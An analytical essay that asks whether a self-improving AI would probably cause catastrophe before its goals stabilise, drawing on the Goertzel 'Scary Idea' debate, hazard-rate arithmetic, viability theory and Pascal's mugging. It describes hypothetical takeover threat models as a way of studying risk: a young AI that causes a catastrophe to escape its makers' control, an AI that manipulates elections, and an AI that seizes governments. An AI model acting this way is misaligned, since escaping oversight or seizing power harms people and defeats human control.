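# Would a self-improving AI pass through catastrophe before it became stable? The case for a significant probability

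## The claim and where the dispute began

A self-improving AI is an AI system, or a line of systems each building the next, whose own work raises its abilities. Many people who have thought about such systems expect them to eventually reach a stable condition, in which nothing important about them changes, especially their goals. Is there a good argument that a self-improving AI would probably do catastrophic harm before reaching that condition, or at least have a significant chance of doing so, even if the condition itself turned out to be good?

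In an invented example, a company's AI designs a better version of itself, and each new version does the same. By the fortieth version, the AI's goals are stable and benign. But the twelfth version, which understood far less about living things, already ran laboratories. It released an engineered microbe to clean polluted rivers, the microbe spread, and a third of humanity died. The later versions would never have made that mistake, but they cannot reverse it. The example is not evidence that anything like this would happen. It only shows when the harm would occur, which is before the AI becomes stable.

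### Self-improvement, takeoff and goals

The process is usually called recursive self-improvement. Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, explained "recursive" with a family tree in *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, an interview in the Harvard Gazette from the autumn of 2026. To list your ancestors, you ask who your parents are, then ask the same about each of them, and so on. In recursive self-improvement, an AI is asked to "make a better AI", and each AI that results is asked to do the same. Each round is one generation, whether the system has altered itself or built a successor. Zittrain added that somebody has to decide what counts as better, and the makers may leave that to the AI as well, so descendants a few generations later could differ greatly from the system people first built and tested. He thought the difficulty of deciding what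 counts as better also made the process hard to start at all.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on code-breaking with Alan Turing, set out the idea in the 1960s, long before current AI systems existed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good was hopeful about this, and his paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." But he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

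Good's argument implies that machine intelligence would keep increasing, but does not establish how quickly. If each generation improves on the last by a smaller margin, or takes longer to build, progress could be slow or could gradually stop. Later writers therefore distinguish kinds of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast or "hard" takeoff, this happens so quickly that people have little hope of intervening. In a slow or "soft" takeoff, it takes years or longer, so people can react to the intermediate generations. A slow takeoff gives people more time to correct problems, but it also means they spend more time with systems that are powerful and not yet stable.

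In this literature, an AI's goals are whatever its behaviour works to bring about, and the term does not imply feelings or consciousness. Alignment is the match between those goals and what people want from the system. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) discussed the proposal to give an AI the right goals before it improves itself beyond human control, and argued that this is hard because human values are complex and difficult to describe exactly. The proposal also depends on timing, because good goals that first appear in an AI's fortieth generation cannot affect what its twelfth generation does.

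### The "Scary Idea"

The dispute over whether anyone had an argument for catastrophe, or only a worry about it, began in earnest in October 2010, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The essay criticized the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machine intelligence as broad as a person's. SIAI later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

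The institute had helped fund Goertzel's open-source project OpenCog in 2008. He had held the title of Director of Research there and remained an adviser. He also had a personal stake, because readers of his blog had been telling him that building AGI without a proof of its safety was equivalent to killing everyone.

Goertzel described the Scary Idea as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race. He said that he had at least skimmed everything on the subject by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known thinker, and had found no clear logical argument for the claim anywhere. So he assembled one himself from four premises he had picked up from conversations and online material. He granted that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises, but he found only one of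 them reasonably plausible and doubted the other three.

He then anticipated the obvious objection that the idea might be true even though nobody has rigorously shown it. His answer, which has outlasted the rest of the essay, was that pointing out that something frightening is possible is a "very different thing from having an argument that it's likely".

Goertzel agreed that AGI is a potential existential risk and that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity, though he said the same of nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to put odds on it. He worried much more about "nasty humans" who would use early-stage AGIs for massive destruction, or who would rush to build a superhuman system that then did harm on its own. He also doubted that anyone could ever supply the proof of safety the institute was asking for,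 because it would rest on assumptions about physics and an exact definition of "safe", and he trusted neither. He proposed instead to build modest early systems, study how they behave, and let humanity decide on the next step with better knowledge.

In the Scary Idea, the final outcome is a superhuman system whose goals have no place for people, and no benign stage follows. Goertzel, the idea's critic, feared what early systems might do in the wrong hands, which is closer to the question of harm before a system becomes stable. He gave no probability for it either. His distinction between what could happen and what would happen applies to both concerns. A story about a catastrophe in the twelfth generation shows that one could happen there, but we still need a reason to think it would.

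Some of the first reactions to the essay appeared in *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), a thread on LessWrong, the group blog where many of the institute's supporters wrote. One reader argued that the danger was already visible in political parties that chase campaign funds and companies that chase money without creating value. The reader doubted that people who cannot restrain these less-than-human optimisers could restrain a superhuman one. Another replied that people are nonetheless better off under such institutions than they were a century ago. The analogy gives some reason to expect that control will be difficult, but it doesn't show how often loss of control would lead to mass death. The reply is a fair reminder that humanity survived that century.

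### A request for numbers

Three days after Goertzel's essay, Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, took up the complaint in *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010). He asked the institute, or anyone convinced of the Scary Idea, to state the probabilities behind it and show how they had arrived at those numbers. He had already raised the general question in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010), which drew more than 500 comments.

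Kruel wanted such a paper to cover, among other things, how likely a gradual, controllable development is compared with an intelligence explosion, whether high intelligence is dangerous by itself, without advanced nanotechnology, what harm might come from slowing AI research down, and why most scientists working on AI disagreed. He cited as a model the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, who had explained why they rated the importance of asteroid deflection as they did. He wrote that the institute's ideas could serve as an urge to caution but were "not compelling without further substantiation".

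Several people answered that nobody could write that paper. One argued that there is no data for the separate steps, and that there will be none until the danger has either destroyed humanity or passed. In this commenter's view, the only available probabilities come from intuition, are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, and would just give opponents something to attack if published. Kruel said he would settle for a formula that let readers insert their own values and compare AI with other risks. Someone else objected that putting made-up numbers through a formula doesn't make them any less made up. Another commenter said that, in their professional opinion, the paper "wouldn't be useful", and invited Kruel to try writing it himself. He declined, citing his lack of education. But a group of LessWrong readers in southern California reported that they had started a fault tree,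 a diagram that breaks a disaster down into the failures that would have to combine to produce it.

The objection about data is serious, but it applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the steps, nobody can justifiably conclude "highly likely" from them.

Some defenders gave up that phrase. One wrote that the point had always been that an AI without a safety proof could destroy humanity, not that it almost certainly would, and that good engineers design for the worst case. When somebody objected that a low enough probability stops mattering, the reply was that even with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive is equivalent to the certain death of 6.5 million people. The next commenter argued that if the same AI also had a 0.2 per cent chance of saving humanity, whoever refused to switch it on would be responsible for 6.5 million deaths. Another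 pointed out that this no longer holds if further work could improve the odds first. All the percentages in this exchange were made up to illustrate how small a risk could justify caution, and none was an estimate of the actual risk.

In a shorter version of the argument, an AI as smart as a person and able to improve itself will do so whenever that serves its goals, and so will the improved version. It ends up far smarter than people, and greater intelligence brings greater power over the physical world. People cannot predict what it will do and so cannot control it, and it could kill them through indifference alone. A critic replied that such arguments support only the claim that the probability of a hard takeoff is "significantly above zero". Still, the critic strongly suspected that a hard takeoff was extremely likely once an AI matched a smart computer scientist, unless its builders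 had given it goals that worked against one, while admitting to having no compelling argument for this.

Hardly anyone in the thread discussed harm that might occur before the AI became stable, but two commenters raised the possibility of war. One asked what an Israeli prime minister should do on learning that an Iranian AI project would probably set off an intelligence explosion within two months. Another thought that even a takeoff lasting years might be hard to stop without war if its makers were reckless. In both cases, the catastrophe would come from people reacting to a self-improving AI before anyone could know what its final goals would be.

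Goertzel predicted that if someone did formalise the argument, uncertainty about the premises would leave the conclusion highly uncertain. No one could say with confidence that building advanced AGI without a safety proof would almost certainly end badly, or that it almost certainly would not. He thought this would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency.

### The 2012 dialogue

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, answered for it in a published correspondence with Goertzel that ran from January to May 2012. By then Goertzel's complaint had sharpened. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University in which Anna Salamon of the institute told students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked for the argument,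 she answered that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost never be friendly. He objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. By his account, she then fell back on saying that the risk was above zero and the stakes were high, so it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he had gone through much the same exchange over the years with five other people from the institute's circle, including Yudkowsky. This is one party's recollection, but some defenders in Kruel's thread had made the same retreat from "almost sure" to "above zero".

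Goertzel asked the institute to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a shared intuition without one. Muehlhauser mostly did the third. He wrote that the idea was commonly held at the institute and that no one had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to try to formalise the arguments, then write up those for whatever he ended up believing. He also pointed to a recent paper he had written with Salamon, which claimed that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. Goertzel found this claim, hedged with the word "could", so cautious that it was almost obvious.

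The two also argued over whether a very intelligent system would keep a pointless goal, such as reshaping every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser expected that it would, because abandoning the goal would make the system less likely to achieve it. Goertzel's intuition was that a system free to revise its goals as it interacted with the world would be very unlikely to end up with that one. Even if Goertzel was right about the system's final goal, the system could still reshape a great many molecules before it gave up the earlier one.

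Neither man changed the other's mind much. Muehlhauser still held that a superhuman AGI would almost certainly pursue something other than what humans want. In the last entry of Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Goertzel observed that the institute's people had strong intuitions but weak arguments, and that their careful reasoning supported only the claim that superhuman AGI "might plausibly kill everyone". He said he was in the same position, since he felt sure that OpenCog, raised properly, would turn out benevolent, but could only defend by argument that it might. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, whereas stopping somebody else's takes either an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria. That may well be how democratic societies work, but it doesn't show which of the two intuitions is correct.

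In 2010 the people who warned about self-improvement worked mostly outside the organisations trying to build AGI. By late 2026 the builders were giving the warnings themselves. In September, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (ABC News, 2026) reported that leading laboratories were saying autonomous self-improvement was near. Later that month, executives joined prominent AI scientists in warning of an intelligence explosion (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). The same companies were working to bring it about (Perrigo, 2026, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*). In November the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement against one of them, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The people giving these warnings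 know the systems far better than anyone did in 2010, which is a reason to take them seriously, but a warning does not contain the argument that Goertzel asked for. In the Harvard Gazette interview, the interviewer said the general view was that current models cannot trigger a human catastrophe. Zittrain passed on sceptics' objection to the argument about future models, which is that if a superintelligence can outwit people "by definition", the premises may already assume the conclusion.

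## Catastrophic states, stable outcomes and the path between them

In the river microbe example, the AI was unstable at its twelfth version and stable by its fortieth. Something must have stopped changing in between, perhaps the AI's goals, its abilities, or the condition of the world around it. These can settle at different times.

### What has to become stable

An AI's goals can stay stable while its effects on people change greatly. For example, an AI that runs a country's electricity grid might have the single goal of preventing blackouts, and keep that goal as its abilities grow. An early version moves power between regions. A later version learns to influence elections and uses this to bring in harsh rationing, because blackouts are rare when people use very little electricity.

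Suppose a shortage of computer chips keeps the AI's abilities fixed, while its engineers retrain it after every election to suit the new government. Its abilities are stable, but its goals are not. An AI can also have stable abilities and goals in an unstable world. If two hostile countries each give control of their missiles to an AI that will never change again, a war could still start at any time. And the world can be stable while the AI isn't, for instance if the AI rewrites itself every day in a sealed laboratory and nobody outside depends on it.

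An AI's abilities might level off for reasons unrelated to its goals. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) treated hardware, learning, code and the goal system as separate levels on which an AI can improve itself. He argued that returns diminish on each level, although gains on different levels may multiply. He also described an "optimization trap", in which an AI expects so much from improving itself that it never returns to its original problem. An AI in that trap could keep the same goal forever without its abilities ever stabilizing.

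From here on, a stable outcome means a condition after which the AI's further changes no longer affect what matters, above all its goals. The AI can still get faster or cleverer, provided that this doesn't change how it treats people. By this standard, the grid AI was still unstable when it ran only the power lines, even though its goal was already fixed.

### The path claim and the end claim

A catastrophic state of the world involves harm on the scale of mass death or humanity's lasting loss of control over its future. The path claim is that the world enters such a state before the AI reaches a stable outcome, whatever that outcome is. The end claim is that the stable outcome is itself catastrophic. The Scary Idea that Goertzel argued against is an end claim.

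An argument for one of these claims may not support the other. Someone who believes that nearly all possible final goals would be fatal to humanity has a reason to accept the end claim, but that belief doesn't establish what would happen along the path, for example at the twelfth generation. Someone who believes that any sufficiently intelligent system will become kind has a reason to reject the end claim, but the system could still cause a catastrophe before it becomes intelligent enough.

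Three kinds of catastrophe are easy to confuse:

- In a recoverable passage, the microbe kills a third of humanity, and the survivors rebuild. The dead stay dead, but the world returns to something like its earlier condition, and the AI goes on to become stable and benign.
- In an irreversible passage, the microbe kills everyone. The AI still goes on to become stable and benign, with no people left to benefit.
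- In a catastrophic end, the AI settles on goals that have no place for people, and it kills them in pursuit of those goals.

Only the two passages make the path claim true. An irreversible passage and a catastrophic end could look identical afterwards, since both could leave a stable AI and no people. To tell them apart, suppose the AI had arrived at its final goals without hurting anyone. The catastrophe belongs to the end if the AI would then have killed everyone, and to the path if it would have looked after people. The difference matters in practice because a method that guaranteed good final goals would prevent every catastrophic end but might not prevent any passage.

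### Hard cases

Suppose the fifteenth version of an AI seizes control of governments and armies without killing anybody, and the fortieth version has come to care about people. If it gives control back after six months, the loss of control was temporary and there was no catastrophe. If it gives control back after two centuries, several generations have lived and died under its rule, and this was probably a catastrophe from which humanity recovered. If it rules kindly but never gives control back, the catastrophe began before the AI was stable and the stable outcome is also catastrophic, because humanity never regained control. Some people would deny that kind rule is a catastrophe. They would have to remove loss of control from the definition and count only suffering and death. By that definition, humanity was very lucky and avoided catastrophe.

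A weak AI may do harm that a strong one wouldn't need to do. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger described a stage of "young AI", slightly above human level, when the system is already improving itself and has to fight for survival. In one of their scenarios, it creates a catastrophe to escape its makers' control. Suppose its goals never change afterwards, and that a stronger version could have escaped without hurting anyone and would then have left people in peace. The young AI was still not stable, despite its fixed goals, because its treatment of people depended on its strength, which was still changing. The catastrophe therefore happened on the path to a stable outcome.

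Turchin and Denkenberger sorted catastrophes by whether they occur before self-improvement begins, during takeoff or after an AI has taken over the world. These stages resemble the distinction between path and end, but they are defined by the AI's power rather than its stability. An AI could take over the world while its goals were still changing, or its goals could become stable years before it had the power to act on them.

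The remaining hard case is war. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how states might handle advanced AI, a state threatens the others whether it loses or keeps control of its AI. Rivals therefore have a motive to attack early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), also thought that systems close to AGI might raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war.

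Suppose that one country bombs another's data centres during the fifth generation and the conflict becomes nuclear, although the AI has done nothing wrong. The path claim still covers this war if self-improvement caused it, but not if the two countries would have fought anyway. The war might also destroy the chip industry, so that no AI ever becomes stable. For the path claim to cover that outcome, "before" has to mean "while the AI is still unstable", whether or not stability comes later. Including war also changes which evidence is relevant, because tests of an AI's behaviour could show that it is harmless but provide almost no evidence about whether a frightened government will attack it.

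### The probability of reaching catastrophe first

To make these definitions more exact, let a state be a full description of the AI and the world at one time, including the AI's goals and abilities, how many people are alive and who controls what. Let C be the set of catastrophic states and S the set of stable ones. In each generation the world moves from one state to another, partly by chance. Let t(C) be the generation in which the world first enters C, and t(S) the generation in which it first enters S, with either time infinite if the world never enters that set. The path claim is true of a history when t(C) < t(S), and the dispute is about how probable that is. If an AI first settles on murderous goals and then acts on them, the world enters S before C, and the history is a catastrophic end.

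The hazard in generation t, written hₜ, is the chance that the world enters C in that generation, given that it hasn't done so already. To get through two generations safely, the world has to survive the first and then the second, so the chances of survival multiply. If the unstable period lasts n generations, the total risk is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

Suppose the hazard is 2 per cent in every generation and the AI takes 35 generations to become stable. Its chance of getting through all of them is 0.98^35, or about 49 per cent, so the total risk is about 51 per cent. Now suppose the hazard starts at 2 per cent but falls by a fifth each generation, to 1.6 per cent, then 1.28 per cent and so on. Even if the process never stops, the hazards add up to only 10 percentage points, and the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. The table adds a case in between. All the hazards are invented to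 illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for real systems.

| Hazard, starting at 2% | Risk after 10 generations | Risk after 35 generations | Risk if the process never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 18% | 51% | 100% |
| Falls by a twentieth each generation | 15% | 29% | 33% |
| Falls by a fifth each generation | 9% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

Two people who agree that the hazard is 2 per cent today could still disagree about whether catastrophe is more likely than not, because that also depends on how fast the hazard falls and how long the unstable period lasts. An argument for the path claim has to address both.

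If the process never ends, catastrophe is certain unless the hazards add up to a finite total, so a falling hazard may not be enough. For example, a hazard of 2 per cent divided by the generation number (2 per cent, 1 per cent, 0.67 per cent and so on) falls forever, but its sum grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually. That could take a very long time, since the cumulative risk after a million generations would still be only about 25 per cent.

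The length of the unstable period is usually uncertain too. Suppose each generation of the AI has a fixed chance h of causing catastrophe and a fixed chance q of becoming stable, and otherwise the process continues. The probability that catastrophe comes first is then h/(h + q). If h and q are both 2 per cent, this probability is one half. If h stays at 2 per cent and q is 20 per cent, it is about 9 per cent. A small chance of catastrophe in each generation is therefore reassuring only if the chance of becoming stable is much larger.

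The hazard might also rise before it falls, if each generation gains the power to do damage. Turchin and Denkenberger estimated that the probability and seriousness of AI failures would peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when AI gains global power, then diminish. They gave no calculation for this judgement, and left the relative probabilities of the different risks to future work. If they are right, the total risk could be large even though the first generation is almost safe. Suppose the hazard is one in a thousand in the first generation, doubles each generation until it reaches 6.4 per cent in the seventh, and halves in every generation after that. The total risk is then about 18 per cent.

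Greater average ability does not guarantee a lower hazard either. Turchin compared two imaginary AIs. One completes ten out of ten tasks of a given difficulty. The other completes nine out of ten harder tasks and fails badly at the tenth. Their average performance is about the same, but he would trust only the first to drive a car. If makers choose each successor by its average score, they could pick systems that are better at most tasks but more dangerous.

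### What the formula leaves out

The formula is exact as long as each hazard is the chance of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. It goes wrong when people estimate one average hazard and treat the generations as independent. Suppose the makers' method is equally likely to be sound, in which case no generation is dangerous, or flawed, in which case every generation carries a 4 per cent hazard. The average hazard is 2 per cent, so the naive calculation over 35 generations gives 51 per cent again. The correct figure is about 38 per cent, the average of zero risk if the method is sound and about 76 per cent if it is flawed.

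Dependence between generations can also increase the risk. A generation may copy a flaw into its successor, or goal drift (an unintended change in what the system pursues) may build up over generations, so that later hazards are higher than the early ones would suggest. People also respond to events. A near miss in the sixth generation might lead governments to stop the process, or it might convince a rival to hurry.

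The formula also counts only the first catastrophe and treats all catastrophes alike. A plague that kills a tenth of humanity ends the calculation just as one that kills everybody does, although after the smaller plague the AI may continue to improve and a second catastrophe may follow. Calculating the probability of an irreversible catastrophe requires a separate, smaller hazard. The formula also counts generations rather than years, so it can't be used on its own to determine whether going slowly would be safer.

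### State risks and step risks

The Effective Altruism Forum entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with distinguishing two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. People facing a state risk therefore have a reason to leave that condition soon. A step risk comes from making a transition, and its total size doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes. Whether to delay the transition depends on the details. The entry suggests AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

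A self-improving AI that takes many generations to become stable could pose two kinds of risk. If the danger lies in switching on each new version, 35 versions carry the same total risk whether they take 35 weeks or 35 years, unless people use the extra time to make the next version safer. If the danger lies in having an unstable system in charge of important things, where it may fail or be stolen on any given day, the total risk grows with time. At 0.1 per cent a week, it reaches about 3.4 per cent over 35 weeks and about 84 per cent over 35 years. It therefore matters whether people wait before or after putting a new version in charge of anything.

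*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* treats the decision of when to launch as a tradeoff. Waiting longer exposes the world to more state risk, but gives people more time to find and reduce the risks of the transition. Bostrom cites a rule, which he credits to Binder (2021), that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard.

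To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose other dangers give the world a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and launching a superintelligence today would carry a 10 per cent risk, which safety research reduces by about a tenth each year. At first, waiting a year lowers the launch risk by about a percentage point and adds only about a tenth of a point of risk from other dangers, so waiting is worthwhile. The yearly reduction shrinks as the launch risk falls, and it equals the added risk after about 23 years, when the launch risk is 1 per cent. The total risk, including the years of waiting, is then a little over 3 per cent, most of it from the other dangers.

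Bostrom recommends less delay, because he counts the ordinary deaths that happen during it as a harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If x is the risk that launching it kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. That figure is the most risk worth taking for people alive today who care only about how long they live, not an estimate of the actual risk. Bostrom set aside the interests of future generations.

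Even so, for many of the settings he tried, the best plan was to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He expected safety research to go fastest just after researchers could study the real system, and warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read the paper as a case for speeding up AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

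Bostrom's model treats the launch of superintelligence as one event that either kills everyone or succeeds. He acknowledged that the real process may be gradual and thought the same considerations would still apply. They may well apply to the question of when to launch, but the path claim is about how likely a catastrophe is between the first self-improving system and the last, and we can't estimate that from a model with a single launch.

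When an AI passes through several generations, hurrying can lower the total risk even if it makes each generation riskier, provided it reduces the number of dangerous generations. By Bostrom's account, Aschenbrenner (2020) found similarly that faster economic growth can improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening a dangerous period, even if it raises the risk in the near term. In the hazard model, 15 generations at 3 per cent carry a total risk of about 37 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for 35 generations at 2 per cent. If the AI needs 35 generations at any speed, hurrying only raises the risk.

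### Reaching safety and staying safe on the way

Mathematicians who study how to manage fisheries, forests and the climate had already distinguished reaching a safe condition from staying safe on the way there. Their field, viability theory, is a branch of control theory that deals with keeping a changing system within acceptable limits. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) sets out the two main concepts of viability theory.

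The viability kernel of a set of acceptable states contains every starting point from which some policy can keep the system acceptable forever. The capture basin of a target contains every starting point from which some policy can bring the system there in finite time. A stricter version of the capture basin also requires the system to remain acceptable until it arrives.

To apply this to AI, let the target be the benign part of S, and let the acceptable states be everything outside C. If the world is in the ordinary capture basin, people can reach a benign stable AI. If it is also in the stricter basin, they can do so without a catastrophe; otherwise they can do so only by passing through one. A world might also be in the viability kernel but outside both basins. People could then avoid catastrophe forever, perhaps by enforcing a permanent ban, but could never reach a benign stable AI.

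Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) mapped such possibilities in detail in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*. They pictured humanity in a boat on a river that runs through sunny regions, which are desirable, and dark ones, which are not. In a "shelter" the boat stays in the sun without any rowing. In a "trench" the boat is in the dark and can never get out. In a "lake" the crew can either row against the current forever to stay in the sun or row to a shelter, which they can reach only through the dark. Heitzig and colleagues called this the lake dilemma, a choice between "uninterrupted desirability" and "eventual safety". Kittel and colleagues added that in some lakes the crew can put off the decision only until a deadline.

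A passage is recoverable if people get through the dangerous period to safety, and irreversible if it ends in permanent catastrophe, at least for the people living through it. A permanent ban on self-improving AI would require effort indefinitely, since it protects people only for as long as somebody enforces it.

Heitzig, Barfuss and Donges, in *A thought experiment on sustainable management of the Earth system*, reported such a dilemma in a simple model of the climate and the world economy, where the present day lies in a lake. Humanity can reach a shelter by moving to renewable energy, but welfare falls below its current level for a few generations on the way. The dark region in that model is far less severe than mass death, and nobody has produced a comparable map for self-improving AI. The result shows that a safe end with no comfortable route to it is mathematically possible, but it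 gives no reason to think that AI is such a case.

Heitzig and colleagues then reduced the dilemma to a thought experiment. Each generation of people can either leave things as they are, which is comfortable but carries a fixed chance of permanent collapse, or make a change that condemns the next generation to suffering but lets everyone after it live well forever. If the chance of collapse is 2 per cent, leaving things alone for 35 generations carries the same 51 per cent risk as in the hazard model, and collapse is eventually certain if no generation ever makes the change. They applied several ethical and economic approaches to the choice and found wide disagreement both between and within them. The generation that suffers didn't make the choice, but it knows that the suffering will end and that its descendants will be safe, whereas the people alive during an AI's twelfth generation would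 have no such assurance.

We can use viability theory to determine whether a policy exists that would keep the world safe, but not to estimate how likely anyone is to follow it. Even if there is a route to a benign stable AI that avoids catastrophe completely, the risk of catastrophe could still be 51 per cent if the people making the decisions can't find that route or can't agree to take it.

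## Possible, worth guarding against, and likely

A safe route to a benign stable AI may exist, but anyone deciding whether to build the next version also needs to know how seriously to take the risk of missing it. In the 2010 dispute, people made claims of very different strength about this risk: that catastrophe is possible, that it is worth guarding against, or that it has a significant chance of happening.

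The river microbe story shows that a catastrophe on the path is possible. An AI that runs laboratories could misjudge what an organism will do in the wild, and nothing known about biology or computers rules this out. The story gives people a reason to look into the danger but little reason to do more, because one can just as easily imagine a twelfth version that stops a natural plague from killing a third of humanity.

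To show that the catastrophe is worth guarding against, one also needs a precaution that would work and some idea of its drawbacks. Suppose biologists had to approve every organism before the AI released it. This check might cause a delay of a few months, and it could be worth that even if the chance of disaster were only one in 10,000. That wouldn't mean disaster was likely or justify every precaution regardless of its drawbacks.

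Claiming a significant chance of catastrophe requires evidence about how often an AI at that stage would make fatal mistakes, how often people would catch them, and how many generations the danger would last. With such evidence, people could compare AI with other dangers, and could reasonably refuse to go ahead even if they expected great benefits. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed two influential arguments for catastrophic risk and advised readers to treat them as aiming at plausibility rather than at proof or a very high probability. They added that some theorists think such a catastrophe unlikely but still want to understand and reduce the risk.

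### The precautionary case

The usual summary of the precautionary principle is "better safe than sorry". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for it was experience with substances such as asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved the link with lung disease, and by the time somebody did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration therefore says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

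Applied to self-improving AI, the argument has five premises:

1. A self-improving AI could credibly cause a catastrophe before it becomes stable.
2. The catastrophe would be far worse than anything people would lose by being careful.
3. Nobody can show that its probability is low enough to ignore.
4. Some available precaution would make it less probable.
5. That precaution would not create a danger of similar size.

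If all five premises are true, people should take the precaution. None of them includes a probability, so the argument appealed to people who had been asked for one and couldn't provide it.

In the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's essay, one reader put the argument into numbers. Continuing to develop AI either gains one unit of value or ends humanity, which loses a million units. Stopping to work out how to make AI safe gains and loses nothing. If the chance of the bad outcome is 1 per cent, the expected value of continuing is

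0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −9,999.01,

so stopping is far better. The reader then supposed that Goertzel gave the Scary Idea itself only a 1 per cent chance of being right. The chance of disaster falls to one in 10,000 and the expected value of continuing rises to about −99, which is still much worse than stopping.

The 1 per cent is an input to this calculation, and the reader offered no evidence for it. The result isn't evidence for it either, because with these values stopping is better at every probability above about one in a million. Another reader thought the 1 per cent was two to three orders of magnitude too high, which would put the probability between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Stopping is still better across that range, so we can't use the result to judge which reader's estimate is right.

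The calculation's other inputs are just as open to challenge: the million units lost in a catastrophe, the zero for stopping, and the one unit gained if AI goes well.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If a large enough loss can outweigh any small probability, people can be made to do almost anything. Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep this promise at one in 10 quadrillion. But the mugger can name any reward he likes, so he offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the promise has an expected value of 100 happy days. Pascal always maximizes expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

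In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaced the magic with human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint will keep a vaccine factory running and so stop a plague that would kill everyone. The descendant gives this a one in a quadrillion chance. But if ten quadrillion people could live in the future, the pint saves ten lives on average. The mugger then points out that every choice, even between two grocery shops, slightly changes the chance of extinction, with no reason to expect these changes to cancel out exactly. Someone who accepted this argument would have to choose shops by their effect on humanity's survival.

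The essay *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes the way people now use the name "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes, including arguments about unsafe AI. In the 2010 discussion, one reader replied that a 1 per cent chance is nothing like the mugger's, since 1 per cent chances come true quite often. That is a good reply if the chance is about 1 per cent, but if it were one in a quadrillion, the argument would be a mugging. The precautionary case about AI therefore needs a reason to place the probability well above the mugger's range, even though none of its premises states a probability.

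*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* suggests changing the decision rule to limit the product of probability and value, so that no single remote possibility can dominate a decision. This limit stops Pascal from giving the mugger his wallet, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how likely the AI catastrophe is.

Another solution is to admit only threats with a credible mechanism, as the philosopher Stephen Gardiner does in his version of the precautionary principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik's version calls for reasonable measures against threats that are "plausible and serious", where plausibility depends on such things as precedent, analogy and coherence with what is already known. The threat from Pascal's mugger has no precedent, but the river microbe passes this test. People have released animals that then spread out of control, such as rabbits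 in Australia, and an AI that runs laboratories could repeat the mistake with something worse.

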